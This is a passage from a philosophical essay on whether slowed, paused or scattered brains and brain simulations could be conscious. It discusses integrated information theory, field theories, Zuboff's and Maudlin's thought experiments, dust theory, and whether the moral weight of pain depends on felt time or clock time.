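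Changing the clock speed makes no difference to any of this, because a slower clock lengthens each update but doesn't change the probability of any transition. The computer would therefore be no more conscious at S = 1. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch suspected that a computer simulating a whole brain would break up into many tiny complexes running at the very fast speed of its clock. The processor that takes a year over each simulated millisecond still performs millions of operations a second, so any complexes in it would be very fast, however slow the simulated brain was.

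This result covers computers with the standard design, in which a processor runs a stored program. Marshall and colleagues argue that a bigger machine of the same design would break up in the same way, but they leave open whether neuromorphic computers, whose physical circuits imitate networks of neurons, could be conscious. They suggest testing the idea with BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic machine whose circuits run about a thousand times faster than real neurons. If such a machine had a brain's causal structure, its winning time step would be about 30 microseconds, and under the theory its high speed would matter no more than the slowness of the artificial brain.

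### Objections to the verdict on computers

Campero and colleagues report that Chalmers has asked why the theory rules out consciousness in ordinary computers. A computer can run a program with exactly the organisation of a system that has high Φ, and under the theory, we search every level of description for the highest value, so it seems the search should find the program. The reply is that Φ is low at every level because the processor still carries all the influence between the program's parts. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the rule about go-betweens, which a functionalist can question.

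Haugeland's demon makes the rule look doubtful. The demon carries the signals between a woman's neurons, and even Searle accepted that she would still understand Chinese. If one demon carries every signal, it is a shared go-between like the computer's processor, so integrated information theory would presumably imply that the woman's unified experience had disappeared or changed completely, although she would talk about it as before. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also criticises this part of the theory, using a thought experiment like Chalmers's in which neurons are gradually replaced.

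A related objection is that some of the theory's predictions could never be confirmed. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three circuits, each made of three on-off units, that all count eight inputs and then give an output. The circuits go through the same overall sequence of states, but one is a single complex with high Φ, one has a lower Φ, and one splits into two minimal complexes. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses the "substitution argument" that critics have built on such cases. If engineers could swap a conscious person's mechanisms for others that gave the same reports without any consciousness, the theory would predict a difference that researchers could never confirm, because they rely on reports to test theories of consciousness.

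Supporters reply that we should test the theory in healthy people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then extend it to machines. The success of the complexity index, which measures how richly parts of a brain affect one another, gives the theory some support. But all the brains in those tests had neurons connected by their own fibres rather than through a shared processor, so the tests provide little evidence for the rule that excludes the simulation.

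The theory also seems to imply that some very simple systems are conscious. *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind* recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's objection that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a high Φ, possibly higher than a human brain's, even while every gate was idle. Supporters can accept this, since they already hold that inactive parts contribute. But anyone who finds a conscious idle grid absurd has a reason to doubt the theory's conclusions about both the slow artificial brain and the computer.

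### Would the brain's electric field survive slowing?

Electromagnetic field theories locate consciousness in the field that the brain's electrical activity produces. The biologist Johnjoe McFadden argues that the colour, shape and position of an object can belong to one experience because the field is a single thing, unlike the brain's many separate neurons. He has predicted that AI based on conventional computing will never be conscious. The neurophysiologist Susan Pockett has defended a similar view, that an experience is identical to a certain kind of pattern in the field.

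According to Campero and colleagues, the neurons that hold a memory change from one trial to the next, which has led some researchers to think that the field holds the stable pattern. In another experiment, neurons in an animal's visual system fired in step when the animal attended to an object and out of step when it did not. Firing in step strengthens the field because the contributions of separate neurons add up. A million neurons in step produce a field a million times as strong as one neuron's, but if their timing is random, most of the contributions cancel out and the field is only about a thousand times as strong.

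An ordinary computer has an electromagnetic field too, but its shape depends on where the chips store their numbers and which circuits are switching. Two computers running the same simulation with different memory layouts would have different fields, and neither field would resemble a brain's. The program could calculate the brain's field, but it would only store the result as numbers. A field theorist will therefore deny that the simulation is conscious at S = 1 for the same reason as at S = 32 billion.

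The slow artificial brain is a harder case, because the brain's field depends on rates. The fluid around neurons is salty and conducts electricity, so any surplus charge that stays still in it soon attracts charges that cancel its effect at a distance. Only currents that keep flowing can maintain a field across the tissue. To a good approximation, the voltage they produce at a given point is

*V* = Σ *I*ₖ / (4πσ*r*ₖ)

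where *I*ₖ is each current, *r*ₖ is its distance from the point, and σ measures how well the fluid conducts. Slowing the neurons makes every *I*ₖ 32 billion times smaller. If the fluid stays the same, the voltages shrink by the same factor. A field of 1 millivolt per millimetre, which is realistic for a living cortex, would fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ volts per millimetre, and random electrical noise would drown it out.

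But leaving the fluid unchanged slows the system unevenly, because charges in the fluid would still rearrange at their old speed while everything else took billions of times longer. If the fluid's conductivity, σ, also fell by a factor of 32 billion, it would match the drop in the currents, and the voltages would return to their original values. The electric field would then pass through the same shapes at the same strengths, only more slowly. Neurons that affect one another through the field, an effect called ephaptic coupling, would still do so in the same way.

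The magnetic part of the field would stay weak, because it depends only on the currents. Just outside the head it is normally about 10⁻¹³ tesla, and in the slow artificial brain it would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ tesla. A theory that required a certain magnetic field strength would therefore make speed essential. But theorists who tie consciousness to the field's unity or topology have no obvious reason to set a minimum strength, since weakening a field by the same factor everywhere doesn't change its shape.

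Functionalists can reply to field theorists by asking whether the field affects when neurons fire. If it does, an accurate simulation has to include that effect, and the simulated person will say everything the original would. If it doesn't, the field also has no effect on what people say about their experiences, and it is hard to see how their reports could be evidence for the theory. A field theorist can accept that the simulation includes the field's effects and still insist that consciousness requires the field itself. Campero and colleagues add that rhythmic activity is compatible with computational functionalism, so evidence that rhythms matter doesn't favour either side.

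### Rhythms and metabolism

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), which Campero and colleagues cite, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that a diagram of which neurons signal to which leaves out much of what a brain does. It omits the large-scale electrical rhythms that pass through the tissue and the ways cells interact other than by sending spikes. He also connects minds with metabolism, the chemical activity by which living things use energy to maintain themselves.

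On this view, a computer lacks what matters for consciousness however fast it runs, because it has no metabolism and only numbers that describe rhythms, not the rhythms themselves. The slow artificial brain has real rhythms, and slowing preserves the relations between them. But it has no metabolism unless its makers gave it living cells.

Metabolism would be very difficult to slow by this much. It depends on molecules drifting through fluid and colliding, and their speed depends on the fluid's temperature and thickness. Slowing their drift by a factor of 32 billion at body temperature would require the fluid inside the cells to be 32 billion times thicker than water, or about a seventh as thick as pitch, a tar-like substance that can take a decade to form a single drop. Even then, the atoms within each molecule would vibrate as fast as before. The philosopher Rosa Cao similarly argues that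 a neuron's functions depend so closely on its materials that no chip could take over all of them. Chemical rates depend on materials too, so slowing every reaction equally would require different molecules, and perhaps none would work.

Campero and colleagues describe Godfrey-Smith's position as a fine-grained functionalism, so his disagreement with other functionalists is partly about how much detail matters. Other functionalists can reply that a simulation could include the rhythms and the chemistry, down to individual molecules if necessary. The program would then need far more memory and computing power, but taking a year to simulate each millisecond of brain activity would still be possible in principle. Godfrey-Smith could answer that calculating a rhythm doesn't produce a real one, which is again an objection to simulation at any speed.

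### Does life tie consciousness to the clock?

Anil Seth comes closest to making physical time essential. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that algorithms fix only the order of their steps, while living systems exist in continuous physical time and must keep themselves going. A program would still be the same program if a century passed between two of its steps, but a cell that stopped maintaining itself for that long would normally be dead. According to Campero and colleagues, Seth thinks that the need to regulate the body extends through every level of an organism, so mind and brain can't be separated the way software and hardware can.

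Seth's argument counts against the simulation at S = 1 too, because a program that happens to run at the speed of a brain would compute the same results at any other speed. Extreme slowness only makes this easy to see. The slow artificial brain differs from a program because its currents flow continuously and its parts can't pause. But it would still fail Seth's test unless it also had to maintain itself.

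A living brain that took a year over each millisecond of activity would fall apart long before it finished a thought if its proteins kept breaking down at the normal rate. A typical brain protein lasts roughly ten days before the cell has to replace it, so the cells would have to replace each one more than 35 times per millisecond of activity. Repair processes that had slowed along with the neurons could not keep up.

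This sets a minimum speed at which living things must repair themselves, but the minimum is lower where decay is slower. Some microbes deep beneath the sea floor seem to take hundreds of years to replace the material they are made of, many thousands of times longer than microbes in a laboratory take. Nobody supposes that these microbes are conscious, but they are alive, so a biological view that requires life for consciousness needn't require life to run at our pace.

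Functionalists can also question the claim that an algorithm fixes only the order of events, since a brain simulation also preserves their relative durations. The computer, too, has to resist decay. In the most common kind of memory chip, each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the machine typically renews it every 64 milliseconds. A computer that took a year to simulate one millisecond would renew every bit about 500 million times.

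Seth could reply that the chip renews its charges only because engineers designed and powered it to do so, whereas an organism produces and repairs the parts that keep it alive. This difference in who does the maintaining is real, but it would remain if the computer ran at full speed. To turn it into an argument about slowness, Seth would have to explain why experience needs self-maintenance and not just control of a body, which a simulation can also do for a simulated body.

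A mixed case is a better test of this. Suppose a living brain's cells fed and repaired themselves at the normal rate while the signals between them slowed to one millisecond of activity per year. The brain would be alive and resisting decay continuously in physical time. But it would take centuries to respond to a drop in blood sugar, so it could not regulate an ordinary body. The slow brain with a camera in a fast garden has the same problem, except that here the brain can't keep up with its own body. A body slowed by the same factor would solve the problem, if chemistry allowed such a body to stay alive.

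## What if neurons fire at different times without affecting one another?

In every slowed brain discussed so far, the neurons make one another fire, even if a signal takes years to arrive. In a scattered brain, a recording or a timetable sets off each neuron separately instead. Anyone who accepts that a brain could be conscious at one millisecond per year may wonder whether they must also accept that a scattered brain could be conscious.

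### A brain in two laboratories

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) is about a rich young man whose body is rotting away. His scientist friends move his brain to a nutrient bath and use electrodes to make its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. They all believe that what a person experiences depends only on the pattern of activity in the nervous system, so it shouldn't matter that the brain is in a bath.

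One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into two halves. The friends plan to join the cut neurons with wires. A colleague, Cassander, worries that the halves may need to touch to have a single experience, and the others reply that the halves could never detect the difference. Then someone notices that signals would take slightly longer to travel by wire or radio than across an intact brain, which would garble the pattern.

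The scientists solve this by giving each half a cartridge programmed in advance with all the impulses the other half would have sent. Impulses no longer have to cross the gap, so none can arrive late. The scientists then move the halves to separate laboratories. Since neither half affects the other, they see no reason to run both on the same day.

Ten centuries later, people across the galaxy each look after one of the brain's neurons, with its own bath and cartridge. They have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, without asking why order should matter. One of them, Spoilar, realises that any neuron could stand in for another of the same type. If timing doesn't matter either, then firing one neuron of each type once would produce every possible experience, and ordinary heads already contain those firings. Spoilar's own beliefs about brains might then rest on experiences produced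 by such unordered firings, so he would have no reason to trust the science behind his conclusion. Zuboff's story ends when the project collapses, because its theory undermines itself unless Cassander was at least partly right.

Cassander and his successors defend several conditions for having an experience:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Proximity | The parts of the brain are next to one another |
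| Causal connection | Activity in one part produces activity in another |
| Synchronization | The parts fire at the right times relative to one another |
| Topology | The parts keep their relative positions and directions |
| Neural identity | The same neurons take part, not replacements |
| Neural context | Each neuron works within its own brain, not in some other network |

Causal connection matters most. Spoilar notices that neurons of every type are firing in a single attendant's head at any given moment, so correct timing and rough proximity can both occur by chance. Positions and identities are harder to match by chance, but it's hard to see why they should matter in themselves, and living neurons replace their own molecules all the time. But if one neuron's firing has to cause the next, a chance firing in a stranger's head can't substitute for it.

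The scientists also gave up causal connection for a poor reason. Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, points out that signals travel much faster through optical fibre than through nerves. If a nerve signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross between the two halves, light in a fibre could travel about 2,000 kilometres in that time. If the halves were further apart than that, the scientists could have slowed everything else in the brain uniformly to match the delay, which would have kept the pattern intact without cartridges.

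### Playing a recording back into a brain

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum retell Zuboff's story using techniques that already work on small numbers of neurons. Their main tool is the voltage clamp, an amplifier that injects whatever current is needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. Researchers have used one to play a recorded spike back into a squid's giant neuron, and the next neuron responded almost exactly as it had to the original spike.

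In the thought experiment, a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every spike in her brain. The researchers then do three things:

1. They clamp every neuron and play the recording back. The clamps override all other input, so her neurons no longer influence one another's firing, but she presses the button again.
2. They block all her synapses, the connections between neurons. The clamps keep every neuron firing as before.
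3. They cut out her visual cortex, move it away and continue the replay. Repeating this would eventually leave her neurons scattered.

If the firing of neurons is what causes consciousness, she sees green throughout. Anyone who denies this has to explain when and why she stops seeing it.

Gidon and colleagues say that, under integrated information theory, she loses the experience as soon as the clamps take over, because her neurons stop constraining one another. Under electromagnetic theories, she may lose it when the surgeons move the tissue and change the field. Gidon and colleagues also argue that nothing in many other theories rules out a scattered brain being conscious. For example, the clamps would reproduce, spike for spike, the ignition that global workspace theory requires.

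That reading of workspace theory is doubtful. During the replay, the clamps determine what the systems for speech, memory and planning do, so those systems can't use any information and nothing is globally available. A workspace theorist could therefore say that the woman loses the experience as soon as the replay starts. Recurrent processing theory has a similar implication if feedback has to change activity in the lower visual areas and not just accompany it.

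Gidon and colleagues also ask why the brain should differ from other organs. A heart whose cells followed a recording would still pump blood, and a stomach would still digest food. But these are effects on blood and food, and the replayed brain keeps its outward effects too, since it still presses the button. Experience might instead depend on the parts affecting one another, as a conversation does. If you recorded both sides of a phone call and played each in a separate room, you would hear every word at the right time, but there would be no conversation.

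Many people seem to think the experience stops at some point in this series. *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?*, a blog post, reports an informal Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro about a similar case, in which the recording is of someone waving at a mirror. Of respondents, 70 per cent thought the experience would return when the recording played. The share fell to 28 per cent with the synapses blocked, 24 per cent with the neurons in laboratories around the world, and 11 per cent if a mistake about time zones then scrambled the order in which the neurons fired.

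The biggest drop comes when the synapses stop working, although full clamping would already have stopped the neurons from influencing one another. Respondents may have imagined normal activity continuing underneath the recording. The post itself also puts the cutoff at the blocked synapses, but because the person could neither remember the episode afterwards nor be changed by it in any way. That is weaker evidence, because people can forget things they experienced.

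### A device that changes nothing

In the replay, neurons no longer influence one another. The brain also loses its counterfactuals, because it would do the same thing whatever it saw. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) describes a way to remove only the counterfactuals.

The researchers simulated a visual system with two input nodes and five neurons in a ring, where each neuron receives signals from the three before it. Green light switches on both input nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switches on only one node and makes only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded the five voltages under green light and replayed them through a clamp that injects current only when a neuron's voltage differs from the recording.

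When the researchers showed the network red light during the green replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current. The neurons excited one another exactly as they would have with the clamp off. But with the clamp on, the network could no longer have responded differently to red, so the researchers call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser".

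Suppose this network, or a much larger one, is conscious of green because of the computation it performs. Functionalists usually hold that a computation includes what the system would have done with other inputs. If so, switching on the clamp changes the computation and might end the experience, even though the network's activity stays the same. If the experience continues, a single fixed sequence of states seems to be enough for it, which makes it hard to explain why many simple objects aren't conscious.

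A functionalist can accept that the clamp matters. A smoke alarm without a battery really is different from a working one, even though the two behave the same when there is no fire. Supporters of integrated information theory already accept something similar about silent neurons. But seeing green seems to be happening now, rather than being an unused capacity.

Another possible reply is that the clamp hides the counterfactuals without removing them. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, each neuron would still respond to different input if the clamp were removed. Gidon and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that with the clamp on, the network can't reach some of its states, so its organisation has changed. They are right about the network and clamp together, but the reply treats the clamp as part of the surroundings, and functionalists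 would need a reason for doing so.

A functionalist could also require only that the neurons actually cause one another's activity. The paper compares the clamp to a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. The device, placed in a man's brain, would make him commit a bad act if he decided against it. He commits the act on his own, so the device does nothing, and Frankfurt concludes that the man is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Similarly, the network under the idle clamp could still be conscious because its neurons cause all of one another's activity. A scattered brain would not be conscious, because the cartridges activate its neurons.

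The puzzle is hardest for simulated brains, because only in a simulation that repeats itself exactly would the clamp never have to act. In a living brain, molecular noise would keep pushing the neurons away from the recording, so the clamp would have to keep correcting them.

### Two machines made of water tanks

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already used idle machinery to argue against computational theories of consciousness. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

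- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period, so adding an inert object that doesn't interact with it makes no difference.
- Running the right program on the right data is enough for a particular experience.
- A system has to perform a nontrivial computation to have that experience.

Maudlin builds his example out of water pipes, though he gives no weight to the feeling that water pipes can't be conscious. A machine called Klara, made of tanks, pipes and a hose, can run the program on any data. A second machine, Olympia, can only reproduce one run. Its designer knows every step of that run in advance, so the tanks can stand in the order in which the run uses them, and a hose moves along the row. Olympia passes through the same series of states as Klara but would do so whatever the data, so its computation is trivial and, by the third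 claim, it has no experience.

Maudlin then adds a Klara beside each stage of Olympia, ready to take over if the data differ from what was expected. This restores the ability to respond correctly to any input, which *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* calls "counterfactual sensitivity". The enlarged machine now runs the program, so by the second claim it has the experience. But on the actual run the data are as expected, so all the Klaras stay idle and the water moves exactly as before. By the first claim, adding them can't have made any difference.

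One weakness is that the Klaras must have some physical connection to Olympia, because they have to be able to detect a change in the data. A functionalist can therefore say that experience depends on how the system is built as well as on its activity. This means accepting that idle machinery can determine whether there is experience, as with the clamp.

Speed plays no part in Maudlin's argument, so if he is right, computation can't explain consciousness at S = 1 either.

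### Can a rock run a mind?

A functionalist who gives up counterfactuals altogether faces a worse problem. Putnam, having turned against functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and tries to answer it. A finite-state automaton is a list of states with rules for which state follows which. Take one that switches back and forth between states A and B, and compare it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity constantly disturb the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its condition during the first minute *s*₁, during the second *s*₂, and so on, and define

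A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

The rock has now gone through the sequence ABABABA. With other definitions, it would have gone through any other sequence, including the states of a brain seeing green.

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the program. To run it properly, the rock would have to go from A to B no matter how it got into A, but slightly different conditions could have sent it somewhere else. It would also have to go to the right next state from states that never came up.

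These demands are surprisingly easy to meet. Chalmers shows that an object meets them if it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting starts a different series, and with enough settings we can label the series so that every state of the automaton has the right successor. Requiring some counterfactuals to hold is therefore not enough to rule out objects this simple.

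His eventual answer is to consider the parts that make up each state. A brain's state combines the states of its neurons. To run the brain's program, a system needs a separate physical part for each neuron, and each part's next state must depend on the others in the right way for every combination. A rock won't meet this requirement by luck, because just 300 on-off neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

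The scattered brain fails this test as well. It has a separate part for each neuron, but a neuron with a cartridge is a clock in Chalmers's sense, because it goes through its own series of states whatever the others do. Adding a dial for choosing among a million recordings wouldn't help, because no neuron's next state would depend on the others.

### A man computed out of order

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) combines slow minds and scattered ones, and shows how easily a reader can move from one idea to the other. The novel imagines Copies, simulated people who run seventeen times more slowly than real time. Paul Durham experiments on his own Copy by calculating complete descriptions of its brain less and less often, first every millisecond of simulated time and finally every ten seconds. The Copy counts to ten in each trial and, apart from nerves, feels the same. The Copy reluctantly decides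 that he would also feel the same if people calculated him on abacuses over thousands of years. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) quotes another Copy's view that "it makes no difference" to run at one instruction per millennium.

All of these slow minds have intact causal links. Durham then computes the Copy's states out of order, sometimes backwards, and the Copy still experiences them in the usual order. The Copy concludes that cause and effect inside the computer are irrelevant and only the pattern matters. If that is right, nobody needs to compute the states. Suitable states could exist by chance, scattered like dust anywhere in space and time, and together make up a mind.

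In *The Dust Theory*, a later set of answers to readers, Egan admits that the backwards run is a cheat, because nobody could find the Copy's state at ten seconds without first working out the states in between. He suggests that Durham could have computed all the states in some obscure code, then converted them to the usual form in a different order. But the states would still have caused one another during the first computation, so any experience may have happened then, before the out-of-order stage replayed them. Egan also agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy would end up with the same memories whatever the order.

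*Dust*, an online critique, objects that all the structure the theory attributes to the states actually comes from how we link them. In the extreme case, a single 0 and a single 1 would be enough for every possible mind, given a rule for which to read next. That rule would contain all the information that was supposed to be in the mind's states. The rock argument has the same weakness, since whoever defines A and B already has to know the sequence.

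Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, but says he has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. To readers who insist that conscious states must cause one another, he replies that, in the theory, causation is nothing more than correlation between states. Even if that is so, a slow simulation differs from a scattered one because its correlations are reliable. The same rule connects each state to the next, and would have done so from a different starting point, whereas specks of dust match a mind only after someone has picked out the ones that do.

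Egan himself objects that if every arrangement of dust counted, observers surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber observers in an orderly world like ours, so we should be surprised to find ourselves in a world with simple, uniform laws. Like Spoilar's discovery, this is a reason to doubt that scattered events are enough for a mind. A commenter in *LessWrong*'s *getting over dust theory* ignores minds made of scattered events because nobody can interact with them. That is a good reason not to plan around them, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing.

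### Slow links and missing links

Suppose the people in Zuboff's galaxy replaced the cartridges with radio links, so that each neuron fired only when signals from the others reached it. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a signal that takes a millisecond in an ordinary brain could take 100,000 years. If everything else in the brain slowed to match, it would run 100,000 times more slowly than a brain running at a millisecond per year, but it would keep every causal link between its neurons. With cartridges, the same neurons in the same baths could run at full speed, but none of them would affect another.

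A pair of neurons shows what each arrangement keeps. In the original brain, a spike in neuron A makes neuron B fire.

| System | Does A make B fire? | Would B have stayed silent if A had? |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Yes | Yes |
| Slow simulation | Yes, after a long delay and through memory | Yes |
| Network under an idle clamp | Yes | No |
| Scattered brain | No | No |

People who think consciousness needs causal links between neurons and people who think it depends on how neurons would have responded to different inputs will disagree about the idle clamp. Without settling that disagreement, both groups can hold that the slow simulation is conscious and the scattered brain isn't.

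Someone who accepts that the slow brain would be conscious may also have to accept that the scattered one would be, depending on their reason. Zuboff's scientists keep asking how a neuron could detect the difference. Anyone who accepts slowing only because no single neuron could detect it should accept the cartridges too, since a neuron can't detect where an impulse came from. Anyone who thinks that having the right states in the right order is enough for consciousness should also accept them. But the argument for equal slowing relied on the neurons still affecting one another in the same ways, which they don't in the scattered brain.

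Chalmers's gradual argument doesn't apply to scattering either. Suppose engineers put a spectator's neurons under the control of a recording, one by one, during a basketball game. At every stage the spectator calls the uniforms bright red, just as a gradually slowed spectator would. But a slowed spectator can still answer an unexpected question or notice a change in the score. The recorded spectator gradually loses these abilities, and by the end would cheer even if the player missed the shot. Chalmers's argument depends on the half-changed person thinking clearly, but the recorded spectator's thought and experience could fade together.

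Blackmon raises the opposite worry. He imagines a master computer that drives every neuron in a brain while blocking the signals between them. Then the computer stops and lets the signals through, and they happen to produce exactly the same firing as the computer would have. If consciousness depends on causal links between neurons, the person suddenly becomes conscious even though no neuron does anything different. Blackmon thinks this looks like magic.

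At that instant, though, there is a physical change: signals begin to pass between the neurons and take effect. Similarly, if a driver takes over from an autopilot on a straight road, the car stays on the same path, but the driver is now steering it. Blackmon himself suggests that the signals may be part of what has the experience, along with the neurons or even instead of them.

His master computer also differs in an important way from the processor in a slow simulation, because it only sends commands to the neurons and takes no input from them, like the cylinder of a music box. A serial processor reads each neuron's state and uses it to work out what the others should do next, so it carries the causal links itself, however slowly it runs.

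There may be no exact number of recorded neurons at which a brain stops being conscious, but researchers could learn from cases where only some neurons are controlled. Gidon and colleagues mention implants that let blind people see by stimulating neurons in the visual cortex. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes should improve this vision only up to a point. Beyond that, the implant would control so many neurons that the experience would begin to fade. The person could still report what they saw, because the implant would not control the rest of the brain. If people kept describing rich scenes while electrodes controlled every neuron in their visual cortex, then links within that area would probably not be necessary for seeing, although links elsewhere in the brain might be.

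## How long would a slowed or paused experience last, and how much would it matter?

Suppose the slowed simulation is conscious, and the person in the simulated garden stubs a toe. The pain feels as if it lasts a second, but a thousand years pass outside the simulation before it ends. Running the simulation slowly could be extremely cruel if the person is in pain for a thousand years, but the speed makes no difference to them if they are in pain for only a second.

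### Pauses and slow clocks

Campero and colleagues quote two puzzles from Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In the first, a computer stops halfway through an experience and restarts 1,000 years later. Shiller asks whether the experience stretches over that time or the subject feels nothing during it. In the second, a computer's clock ticks once every thousand years and the computer does nothing between ticks. Shiller asks whether its experiences would be periodic.

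The simulated person couldn't tell us whether their pain lasted through the pause. When the computer restarts, its memory contains exactly what it did before, so the person carries on with the same thought and later describes a brief, unbroken pain. They can't have felt the pause drag on either, because that takes a working brain. So if the pain does last through the pause, it doesn't feel any longer to them.

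Whether an experience continues through a pause depends on whether a fixed pattern in memory is enough for experience. If consciousness is also something a system does, the experience stops and later resumes, like a chess game adjourned overnight with the position left on the board. Integrated information theory seems to imply the same, even though it allows silent neurons to contribute to consciousness, because the parts of a frozen brain can't affect one another. Anyone who thinks a stored state is enough for pain would also have to worry that backup copies might be in pain.

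A machine with a very slow clock spends nearly all its time paused. Lowering a chip's clock speed lengthens the wait between bursts of signals without slowing the signals themselves, as a commenter points out on Mogensen's online post *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, which summarises his work on time and welfare.

Suppose special hardware advances a whole simulated brain by 0.1 milliseconds per tick, and its circuits take a nanosecond to settle after each tick. At one tick every thousand years, one second of experience would need 10,000 ticks and take ten million years. The circuits would be active for a total of ten millionths of a second. If experience requires circuit activity, it would occur for one nanosecond every thousand years.

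A single flash would probably be too little to count as an experience, but together the flashes could make up a second that seemed continuous. As Mogensen notes, an experience of a round, red patch isn't round or red, so an experience of something as continuous needn't itself be continuous. At full speed, the same hardware would also work in flashes, with gaps of a tenth of a millisecond between them.

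The uniformly slowed artificial brain has no idle periods. Its experience can't stop between steps, so it would presumably stretch.

### Three models of hearing a melody

When you hear the note C followed by D, you seem to hear the change from one to the other as well as each note. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) sorts explanations of this into three main models, which have different implications for a pause between the notes.

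In the cinematic model, experience is a series of motionless snapshots, and we only seem to perceive change directly. The encyclopedia classes Tononi and Koch's version of integrated information theory as cinematic because they describe each experience as covering about a hundred milliseconds. At one simulated millisecond per year, each snapshot would last about a century. A pause between snapshots would add a gap or make one snapshot last longer, but it wouldn't interrupt an experience of change, because the model doesn't include any.

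In the retentional model, each experience is instantaneous, or nearly instantaneous, but represents a short stretch of time. When you hear the note D after C, you are also aware of C as having just happened. A thousand-year pause between the notes would not change this, because the restarted brain would still contain the trace of C, and the person would hear D as following immediately.

On the extensional model, the experience itself is extended in time, so its C part occurs before its D part. If hearing the two notes takes 300 milliseconds in a living brain, it takes 300 years in the slowed one. A pause would then split a single experience in two. A supporter of the model could say that an experience can have a gap in it, like a play with an interval, or that the person heard two separate notes and never heard the change. The second answer is hard to believe, because the pause makes no difference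 to anything the person later thinks or says about the melody.

The extensional model is appealing partly because of the natural idea that our awareness of an event lasts as long as the event. If a traffic light in the simulated garden changes from red to green, the change and the person's awareness of it both take centuries, so slowing the person and the garden equally is consistent with this idea. A stricter view, which Mogensen calls controversial, is that an experience must have any temporal property it represents. If this applies to durations in seconds, a pain that lasted a thousand years could not represent itself as lasting one second. But the view could instead be about relative durations, in which case a pain that represents itself as twice as long as an itch need only last twice as long as the itch.

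Most brain theories of consciousness are of little help in choosing a model. According to the encyclopedia, Kent and Wittmann argue that these theories mostly concern processes shorter than 300 milliseconds, whereas hearing a change can take up to several seconds.

Language models are often idle between steps. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a computer could stop for any length of time between tokens without changing the output. William James wrote that a mind with no sense of what had just passed or was about to come would be like a glow-worm's spark, which lights up only the point it covers. Shanahan resists applying this image to language models, because each step uses the conversation so far and predicts what comes next. He also doubts that there is a hidden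 fact about how such a system would experience time. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the chips often interweave computations for many conversations. If those computations would be conscious on their own, it's unclear whether the interwoven ones would amount to many minds or at most one.

### Lasting and seeming to last

In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello describe a principle, proposed by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, that every experience occupies the same interval as the physical process that corresponds to it. Under this principle, if the process corresponding to a pain takes a second in a living brain but a thousand years in the slowed simulation, the simulation's pain lasts a thousand years.

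The principle follows if experiences are identical to physical processes. It is also natural if experiences merely depend on those processes, as a party depends on its guests and lasts exactly as long as what they are doing. This pattern may have exceptions, since what a word means today depends on how people have used it for years. Builes and Impagnatiello think that dualists, who hold that experience isn't physical, can resist the principle most easily. Dualists could say that the brain's activity causes the experience, which then occurs at the end of that activity or afterwards. The simulated person's pain could then be a brief event at the end of the thousand years.

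Lee's principle doesn't determine how long the pain seems to last. Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguish when a brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening, and the same distinction applies to durations. It can take an hour to read a novelist's description of a single second. In the same way, the pain could last a thousand years and seem to last a second. The person would not be mistaken, because the pain did last a second by every clock in the garden.

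The principle also doesn't settle whether pain continues during a pause. If the physical basis of the pain is activity, the pain is interrupted, but if the basis includes a stored state, the pain continues.

### One second of pain or a thousand years?

In a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle of the subjective rate of time, under which we should measure the length of an experience as the subject experiences it, where that length matters morally. The simulated person's pain then counts as one second, rather than the thousand years (about 32 billion seconds) that pass on the clock beside the machine.

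Suppose you could prevent either the simulated person's second of pain or an ordinary person's minute of equally intense pain. The minute is 60 times as bad if felt duration is what counts, but the simulated pain is about 500 million times as bad as the minute if clock time is what counts.

If an experience mattered more the longer it lasted in clock time, changing a simulation's speed would seem far too easy a way to do good. An operator could spare someone centuries of agony by speeding up the computer, although the person would never notice the difference. The operator could also stretch one pleasant second into a thousand years of pleasure by slowing the computer down, and the more slowly it ran, the less computing each year of pleasure would need.

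Duration has to be measured by a clock that moves with the sufferer, so Mogensen uses proper time. He would also need to decide whether to count idle periods. The table lists several ways to produce pain that feels one second long.

| System | Felt duration | Clock time, including idle periods | Clock time, excluding idle periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
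| Full-speed artificial brain, paused partway | 1 second | 1,000 years | 1 second |
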